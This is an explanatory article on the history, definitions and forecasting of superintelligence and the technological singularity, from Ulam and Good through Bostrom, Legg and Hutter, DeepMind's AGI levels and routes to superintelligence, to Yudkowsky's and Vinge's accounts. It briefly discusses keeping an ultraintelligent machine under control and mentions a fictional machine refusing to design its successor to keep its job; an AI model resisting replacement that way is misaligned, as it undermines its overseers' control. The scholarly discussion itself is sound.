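# Superintelligence and the technological singularity in debates about AI forecasting

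## Where did the two ideas come from?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast, or so strangely, that earlier ways of predicting events stop working. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat the two as one subject because many of them expect superintelligent machines to cause the singularity. Forecasters disagree about whether machines that match people would stay near that level for decades or far surpass it within months.

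The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of a mathematician, where it described technology in general. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known statement of the argument about machines that design better machines, under the name "intelligence explosion", but the argument is older.

### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

In the memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it makes in how people live. As Ulam paraphrased it, this acceleration appears to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

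In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where its size grows without limit. Near an "essential" singularity, a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. Both men knew the technical sense, but Ulam did not indicate how strictly either of them meant it.

Ulam's sentence is thin evidence of what von Neumann believed. It is a friend's recollection, without quotation marks or a date, and leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer of 30 December, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste", though he still had time to change it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), the mathematician and novelist who later made the term popular, took von Neumann himself to have used the word. Vinge also noted that von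 Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman minds. Ulam's sentence supports this reading, because it doesn't mention thinking machines.

Ulam admired his friend von Neumann as a forecaster, with a reservation. He recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War had proved correct. After the war, however, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but none came.

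Von Neumann did consider machines that build better machines, but in a different setting. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writings on AI risk by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, quotes lectures that von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in 1949. He argued that automata below a critical level of complexity can only build automata simpler than themselves. Above that level the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. This argument is much closer to Good's later one than the remark about a singularity is, and Ulam did not connect the argument with the remark.

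### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good was chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, according to a book excerpt on the reading service Bookmate. By the early 1960s he was working at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished revising it in May 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

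Good argued that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of human beings. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all such activities, including designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He offered no further support for "unquestionably", and the argument needs some, because a machine can be a better designer than any person and still be unable to make the next improvement.

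Good then added that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition requires only that the machine be willing to explain how to control it, even if its builders don't know how. The condition applies to the claim about the last invention, not to the explosion. On his account, the explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile.

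According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote this passage almost always leave out the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival depend on building such a machine early. The criticism is partly fair, since the entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the History of Information website, ends the quotation just before the proviso, but Vinge quoted the passage in full. Good himself left out the proviso when he repeated the claim in his conclusions, where he also predicted that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

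History of Information also credits the idea to the 1965 paper, but Good had described it earlier. He pointed readers to three of his earlier texts, from 1951, 1959 and 1962. The 1959 report, which lukeprog's timeline quotes, already described machines designing better machines, followed by an "explosion". Good wrote that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 condition that the machine be docile was a second, less demanding formulation of the problem.

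*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes more fully how he thought the explosion would start. At the time, the best evidence for intelligent machinery was a handful of programs that played draughts or proved elementary theorems. Good proposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but raising the cost by a further small percentage would be enough for the potential of "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" development to mean progress far faster than any science had ever made.

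Good returned to cost in the 1965 paper to answer B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that there was no need to build a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested, half joking, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the machine might secure humanity's survival or make humanity redundant.

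### The rest of the paper: memory and meaning

Good's section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of the paper's 58 pages. Going by the table of contents, roughly forty pages cover communication, recall and meaning. The longest section sets out a theory of how the brain remembers. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Its designers would therefore benefit from knowing how the brain handles language.

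Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that are all active within the same quarter or half second and partly suppress the rest of the cortex while the assembly lasts. One assembly might correspond to a word or a familiar phrase. Good added the *subassembly*. He supposed that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it stay active for a while, typically about ten seconds. These remnants, together with the current assembly and input from the senses, determine which assembly becomes active next.

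His example was the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If the brain had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the digit just spoken could not determine the next one, because the same digit is followed by different digits in different places. But if no six-digit sequence occurs twice in the first 500 digits, the last six digits are always enough to determine the next. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. The subassemblies left over from the last six digits could carry this information.

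Good applied the same mechanism to meaning. He suggested that the physical form of a statement's meaning is the set of subassemblies that the statement leaves active, so two statements mean nearly the same thing when they leave similar sets active. This arrangement saves storage. Suppose people can express each idea in a hundred sentences. A brain that linked sentences to sentences would need 10,000 links for every pair of associated ideas, whereas a brain that linked meanings would need one. Good admitted that the hundred was a pure guess, but he expected a machine to need to save storage in the same way.

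He called the whole paper speculative and offered no blueprint. Some of the engineering has aged badly, such as his suggestion that artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. His general bet on large neural networks, which learn by strengthening and weakening their connections, has held up much better. None of this directly supports the explosion argument, which would apply just as well to an ultraintelligent machine built on other principles.

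### Terms that later forecasters use

Good's definition covers only machines far more capable than the ablest human. Later writers usually start lower, with *human-level AI*, meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Many of them call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The machine that Bowden thought it pointless to build was of this kind.

*Takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A rapid takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years or decades.

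*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It need not involve a single machine rewriting itself. Good allowed for both a machine that designs its successor and one that improves itself. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, and said that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

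*Training computation* is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. A present-day model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, most of them the strengths of connections in a neural network. Developers set these numbers by running the network on large amounts of text or on practice tasks and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the results. Forecasters use training computation because they can estimate it for many models, old and new, and because more of it has generally produced more capable models. However, it measures only an input, and a developer with better algorithms can get a more capable model from the same amount.

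A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, for instance several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers give the same tasks to successive models and compare the scores. They learn little from a benchmark once the best models solve nearly all of it, and a model with a high score may be less skilled at work that the test leaves out.

### Three claims that people run together

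Later writers have often combined Ulam's sentence and Good's argument into a single prediction. That prediction contains at least three claims, and any of them could be false even if another is true.

The first idea is that machines will exceed human ability. It doesn't specify when or how quickly, so someone could accept it and still expect machines to take a century to pass us. In 1962 Good considered the possibility that machines might instead hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work. In that case, he thought, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. But he considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

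A second claim is that machines will design better machines quickly, and Good's text supports it less than his vocabulary suggests. The 1965 paper gives no timetable for the explosion. The remark about double the cost concerns money, and each generation of machines might still need ten years to design and build the next. The 1962 essay is more definite about speed, describing "giant strides every month" on pressing problems such as those of medicine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include speed in their definition of an intelligence explosion or technological singularity, which they describe as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

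One argument that nobody can foresee the result starts from the gap in intelligence. Lukeprog's timeline quotes Julius Lukasiewicz, who in 1974 thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. If he was right, the difficulty would remain even if the gap took a century to open. In the conversation Ulam remembered, a similar conclusion rested on the pace of technology alone, without superior minds. In 1965 Good called the transformation unimaginable, but three years earlier he had imagined a fair amount of it, including mass unemployment, overpopulation as machines eliminated disease, and machines that give political advice.

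Writers do not all mean the same thing by "singularity". David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, treats it as another name for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of machines. This definition combines the first two claims and leaves out the third. Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and unpredictability as a consequence. The difference affects what counts as evidence. A steep rise in benchmark scores would help show how fast machines are improving, but it would provide very little evidence about whether people could predict what a superintelligence would do.

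The main texts, in order, are these:

- **1965:** Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine.
- **1983:** Vinge's short piece in the magazine *Omni*, the earliest example of the word in this sense in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*.
- **1989:** Hugo de Garis's *What If AI Succeeds?*, on the "artilect", his word for an ultraintelligent machine.
- **1993:** Vinge's essay for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
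- **2005:** Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which relies on long-run trends in technology.
- **2010:** Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which drew 26 responses.
- **2014:** Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

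## What would count as superintelligence?

Good's strict 1965 definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Later writers agree that a superintelligence must broadly outperform people, but they disagree about which people to compare it with, which tasks to count, and whether a large group of machines can be one superintelligence. A forecast therefore depends on the definition it uses, because the same machine may meet one writer's definition and fall far short of another's.

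### Bostrom's two definitions and three forms

Many later definitions of superintelligence resemble those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions exclude a chess program, however strong, because it has only one skill. Neither requires consciousness or any particular kind of hardware.

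In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no single person can, because he did not regard them as intellects and because they are worse than one person at some things, such as holding a conversation. In 2014 he allowed that a group could be superintelligent, and distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. For example, a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

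Speed alone may not amount to greater intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and argued that the first need not bring the second. If everyone in a simulated society speeds up equally, its members experience progress at a normal pace. People outside soon cannot follow events there, so they cannot tell whether the society has become more intelligent or only faster. If a person could not solve a problem even with unlimited time, a faster copy of that person could not solve it either. Bostrom's speed form makes sense as a form of superintelligence if the test is how much a mind achieves in a year, but not if the test is which problems it can solve at all.

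### A formula for intelligence

Bostrom's definitions rely on words such as "greatly" and "virtually all", and he gave no scale for either. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had already tried to define intelligence mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

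An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent then chooses an action. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses whether tossing two coins will give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1. A more intelligent player would keep count of the results and change the guess if the coins seemed biased.

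The formula combines an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including whatever earns a reward there.
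- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth. Mediocre performance in the first therefore adds far more to the score than perfect performance in the second.

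Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose the weights to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They pointed out that intelligence tests also reward this. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

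IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation. The basic program is poor at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

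AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment in E that is consistent with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The score has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can approach the true value but never be sure of reaching it, so a practical test is not straightforward.

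The weights have also drawn criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The practical worry behind this dispute is that very simple environments dominate the score and may have little to do with the tasks people care about. An agent that mastered many tiny puzzles could in principle outscore one that could run a hospital. Even without this problem, the formula would rank agents without specifying when one becomes superintelligent.

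### From percentiles to teams of experts

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind later proposed a scale that does have thresholds. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 2 requires at least the 50th percentile of these adults, Level 3 the 90th and Level 4 the 99th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which borrows the scale, describes Level 5 as outperforming 100% of humans. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence.

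A general system's level is the minimum that it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise its rating. "Most" is weaker than Bostrom's "virtually all". A system slightly better than the best person at each task would reach Level 5, whereas Bostrom asked for a large gap. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new tasks and to recognise when to ask a person for help. Physical skills make a system more general but are not required.

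Three years later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) set the bar much higher by comparing machines with organisations instead of individuals. Most of the group, which includes both Legg and Hutter, work at Google DeepMind. The paper defines ASI, or artificial general superintelligence, as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably do better than they did, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

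The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010. Without such a limit, people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for help. The group also considered calling a system superintelligent once it performs as well alone as it does with many people helping. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test, partly because it could set the bar even higher, since people who use AI well might still add something to the work of even a very powerful system.

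Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person, so the gap between AGI and ASI is very large. A machine could reach Level 5 by outperforming every individual at every task and still achieve less than a well-run research field. Evidence that AI will soon surpass the best individuals is therefore not evidence that ASI in this sense will arrive equally soon. But they count millions of copies of one AI working together as a single system, which makes ASI easier to reach than it first appears.

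### One system under each definition

An imaginary system beats everyone at mathematics and programming but cannot do physical tasks that a child manages, such as tying shoelaces or clearing a table. Its physical limitations are more striking, but it may also be poor at other intellectual work, such as medicine, negotiation or history. To separate these two gaps, the report's table adds a second imaginary system, which is far better than any individual at all non-physical work but equally incapable of the physical tasks.

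| Definition | Superhuman at maths and code only | Far beyond any individual at all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | Yes, if tying shoelaces is not an "intellectual activity" |
| Bostrom (1998 and 2014) | No | Yes, if physical skills are not among the domains that count |
| Legg and Hutter | A score that depends on how well it learns other tasks | Probably a higher score, but there is no pass mark |
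| Morris and colleagues | No, because it is superhuman but narrow | Yes, at Level 5 |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Only if it also beats large teams of experts |

The first system is too narrow to meet any of the definitions that set a threshold. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues do not count two real systems from DeepMind as ASIs: AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins.

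Legg and Hutter's measure is harder to apply. If the first system could only prove theorems and write programs on request, it would resemble Deep Blue and score poorly. But if it could write a small learning program for each new environment, it might score very well. The formula does not require a body, since an action is a symbol that the agent sends. Tying shoelaces would be one more environment, with a small weight.

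The physical gap is hard to judge because writers draw the line between mental and physical ability in different places. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics predictions out of their paper, yet "virtually all tasks and domains" of human activity would seem to include nursing and plumbing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists ten mental faculties for comparing AI with people. One of these, "generation", covers movements as well as speech and text, so a system that could not control a hand would be weak there.

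Other tests require physical skills. Morris and colleagues discuss five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for judging AGI, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen. The second system in the table would fail this task, so it could be a Level 5 superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition without passing Marcus's test for AGI.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

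No definition can settle whether a machine like the first system, superhuman at mathematics and code, would soon become superhuman at everything else. It might if intelligence is mainly one general ability, but if intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers might have to work on each in turn.

Experience with people seems to support the idea of a general ability. Those who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard subjects easily too, so a mathematics exam is a reasonable way to select people for difficult jobs. But this doesn't mean that teaching someone more mathematics will make them a good lawyer, and it is even less clear that such training would work for a machine. AI may also have advanced quickly in mathematics and programming because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program, which lets developers give a model vast amounts of practice with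 reliable scores. Few other fields have this advantage, and no comparable check exists for whether a decision about a child's schooling is a good one.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relationships, so it is not a single quantity that must be either above or below the human level. They also doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because people owe most of their abilities to groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect future gains to come from societies of people and AI agents, and they think the picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

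Part of their evidence comes from a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas took part in the study, which found that the models' reasoning is not only longer but also resembles a debate in which different perspectives question and check each other. When the researchers prompted and strengthened this kind of conversation, they found that it helped explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The behaviour increased when developers rewarded only correct answers, even though nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves.

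This finding supports the larger conclusion only weakly, because it concerns how a model reaches an answer, while the definitions above concern how good the answer is. A single model that debates with itself could still outperform everyone. The historical argument is stronger as a criticism of the usual comparison with a lone human. A scientist with a library, colleagues and instruments can do far more than the same person alone, so a definition that leaves these out sets too low a standard. Genewein and colleagues largely accept this point, since their definition uses teams of experts.

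The many dimensions of intelligence do not rule out superintelligence, either. Burnell and colleagues agree that intelligence is multidimensional and propose reporting a profile across their ten faculties instead of one number. Most profiles are hard to rank, since a system might have an excellent memory and poor social understanding. But a system far ahead of people on all ten would be ahead however anyone weighted them. Bostrom's 2014 definition requires roughly this, a clear lead in nearly every area, and does not need a single scale of intelligence. The objection is more damaging to Legg and Hutter, who need a single scale, and to anyone who treats high scores in a few subjects as a sign of general superiority.

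Burnell and colleagues would profile AI systems by comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system at the 99th percentile for every faculty would match almost anyone in that sample, but not necessarily a leading surgeon or physicist. The researchers call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result.

Those who expect one general ability also reply that the important ability is learning. Legg and Hutter suggested that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as a problem allows, not a store of existing skills. They observed that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A machine that learned any task much faster than people could begin with narrow skills and broaden them quickly.

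This reply is plausible, but even an excellent learner needs patients, customers or experiments to improve at medicine, business or chemistry, and these take time to produce results however fast it learns. The dispute is partly empirical. The idea of a general ability would gain support if training AI on mathematics and code produced large gains in unrelated work with little extra practice, as would the idea of many separate skills if each new field continued to need its own data and scoring method.

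Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence addresses a different part of the objection, because he never required a superintelligence to be one mind in the ordinary sense. The human and machine societies that Evans and colleagues describe could qualify if they outperformed existing systems by a large enough margin. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Bostrom describes collective intelligence as "collective intellectual problem-solving capacity". The two sides disagree more about which kind of system to expect, and whether people would remain an essential part of it, than about what would count as superintelligence.

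However, collective superintelligence is difficult to measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that most AI benchmarks test agents working alone. Such tests could miss a collective superintelligence made up of individually unremarkable agents, or overrate a strong model that works badly with others.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might advance from the level of one ordinary person to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, groups of cooperating agents, and recursive self-improvement. AI could follow more than one of these routes at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

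Scaling means continuing to increase computing power, data and model size. The paper estimates that *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. It multiplies three yearly trends: 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, 2.5 times more investment and 3 times more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down.

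More computing power does not automatically produce more intelligence. Nearly all realistic problems, including chess, have too many possibilities to search blindly, and progress has come from searching more cleverly. Developers may also run short of high-quality human text later this decade, though models might generate useful training data through simulations and practice. Even so, the group finds it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than today, would amount to ASI. They are mainly uncertain whether the growth can last long enough.

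The second route depends on new methods. Today's developers train a large neural network and then leave its internal numbers fixed. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this will not be enough even for AGI. They separate extensions of the current approach, such as letting a model go on learning after its release, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or a different kind of hardware. Many researchers are already working on extensions. Paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, because nobody knows what they will be, so any prediction that only extends existing trends could overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

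On the third route, superintelligence emerges from many agents of roughly human-level ability. They might trade in a market or form something like a fully automated company. Human organisations need layers of management partly because people exchange information slowly. An AI chief executive could talk directly to every employee, so a large organisation would need fewer layers. It is unclear how much such a group would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from specialists with different knowledge, and it is an open question whether thousands of copies of one model would complement each other in this way or make the same mistakes.

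The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, a term Genewein and colleagues use broadly. In the "genetic" kind, AI systems write better code and designs for their successors. In the "memetic" kind, they produce proofs, tools and other data that later systems can reuse. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. In the "cooperative" kind, specialised agents save resources and use the savings to support more agents and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human specialisation, arguing that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned.

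Each kind of self-improvement needs a way to tell whether a change has made the system better. This is fairly simple in a game, where the result is clear, but much harder for general ability above the human level, because people may be unable to judge the work. The group thinks self-improvement could stall for this reason, but leaves open whether it would lead to explosive progress, fade out quickly or fall somewhere in between.

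The routes lead to different kinds of superintelligence. Running more and faster copies of a human-level system would produce something like Bostrom's speed and collective forms, without making any single copy smarter. A forecaster who expects superintelligence through numbers alone needs to explain how the copies would work together. New methods and better designs seem more likely to produce his quality form, but forecasters who expect a smarter individual system need to explain where the better design would come from.

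### How companies and governments use the word

In the past two years, people have also begun using "superintelligence" to describe products and policies. Its meaning in these uses ranges from something close to Bostrom's definition to something much more modest.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the word strictly. Its accompanying text describes systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Level 5, but the systems must also outperform humans by a significant margin. The statement's signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

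Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the word differently in a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence". He described an AI that knows its user well and helps with that person's goals, relationships and creative projects, and contrasted this with using centrally directed AI to automate all valuable work. The letter is mainly about who would control the technology and what it would be for. A very good assistant could fit much of his description without surpassing experts at anything.

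In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. He favoured systems that concentrate on particular problems, such as those in medicine. Under the definitions of Bostrom and of Genewein and colleagues, a system that was superhuman only at medicine would not be a superintelligence. A specialised system may be easier to control, but calling it a superintelligence changes what a prediction of "superintelligence" means.

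Governments have also adopted the term. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, which could apply to AI at any level of ability.

The term "AGI" is also used for different levels of ability. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They place this at Level 4 of their scale, one step below superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person. Two companies could therefore announce AGI in the same year and mean very different systems, and the forecast time from AGI to superintelligence would be much shorter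 under OpenAI's definition.

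## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is an event, a period, or a change in the pace of events that affects a whole society. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation. Superintelligence, by contrast, is a level of ability that a particular system has or lacks at a given time. People would test a machine to find out whether it was superintelligent, but they would have to compare the world before and after to find out whether a singularity had occurred. A machine could be superintelligent without a singularity having taken place, for example if that level of ability had been reached gradually.

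### Three schools of thought

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers' views of the singularity into three schools, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each school, he gave a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of *accelerating change*, held by advocates such as Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The core claim would be true if a good measure of technology, such as output per person, rose by more in each period than in the one before. To support the strong claim, forecasters would also have to publish dates in advance and turn out to be right. A curve drawn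 through a list of past breakthroughs is much weaker evidence. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that people have more data about recent times, find recent events more dramatic, and can easily pick events that fit.

The *event horizon* view of the singularity is named after the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The view's core claim is that smarter minds would make the future different in kind, not just more technologically advanced. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future.

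One could test a modest version of this by scoring forecasts. If careful forecasters became as unreliable about the next five years as they used to be about the next twenty, the prediction horizon would have moved closer. The comparison with the past is necessary because, as Sandberg notes, experts are usually poor at long-range forecasting. The strong version is easier to refute than to confirm, since it would fail if one substantial forecast about life after superintelligence came true for the reasons the forecaster gave.

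Good's argument is the best-known example of the *intelligence explosion* school, which is also Yudkowsky's own. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each led to an average of 0.9 others, a single improvement would produce about ten in total, including itself, before the process died out, whereas at 1.1 the process would keep growing until it met some limit.

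To confirm this claim, observers would need to find that machines were doing much of the design work, that their work made the next generation arrive sooner or improve more, and that this continued for several generations. Better machines alone would not be enough, because human engineers might be responsible for them. Sandberg thought that historical data could probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion or the event horizon. Fitting a curve to past data assumes that the process has already begun, but either of these could begin with a machine that does not yet exist.

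Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, to predict the technology of 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecaster claims to foresee what it will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its present pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim.

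Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of the term and arrived at much the same three main groups. His list also includes a shift to a new form of social organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and an inflexion point after which progress begins to slow. Yudkowsky did not count the inflexion point as a school of thought because it is only a definition, with no argument about why that moment would matter. Sandberg also listed infinite progress in a finite time. He found few people, if any, who considered this plausible, but he thought the word "singularity" had led critics to assume that everyone who used it believed such progress was plausible.

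One of the nine meanings is the emergence of superintelligence, but even in this sense the singularity is an event, not the superintelligence itself. Sandberg added that under any of the meanings, a singularity might be local, affecting one machine or a small group, or might involve the whole economy. He also said it might unfold at the speed of computers or over historical time.

### Vinge's version

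Vinge combined several of these meanings. In an interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had reasoned that once anyone built a machine as intelligent as a human, things would soon be very different. People would no longer provide the creative impetus, so the results would be "in some sense unknowable".

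In his 1983 *Omni* piece, Vinge compares the singularity to the centre of a black hole. He also treats it as a practical problem for novelists. He thought that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for readers to understand its world.

The 1993 essay gives four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Developers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
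- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

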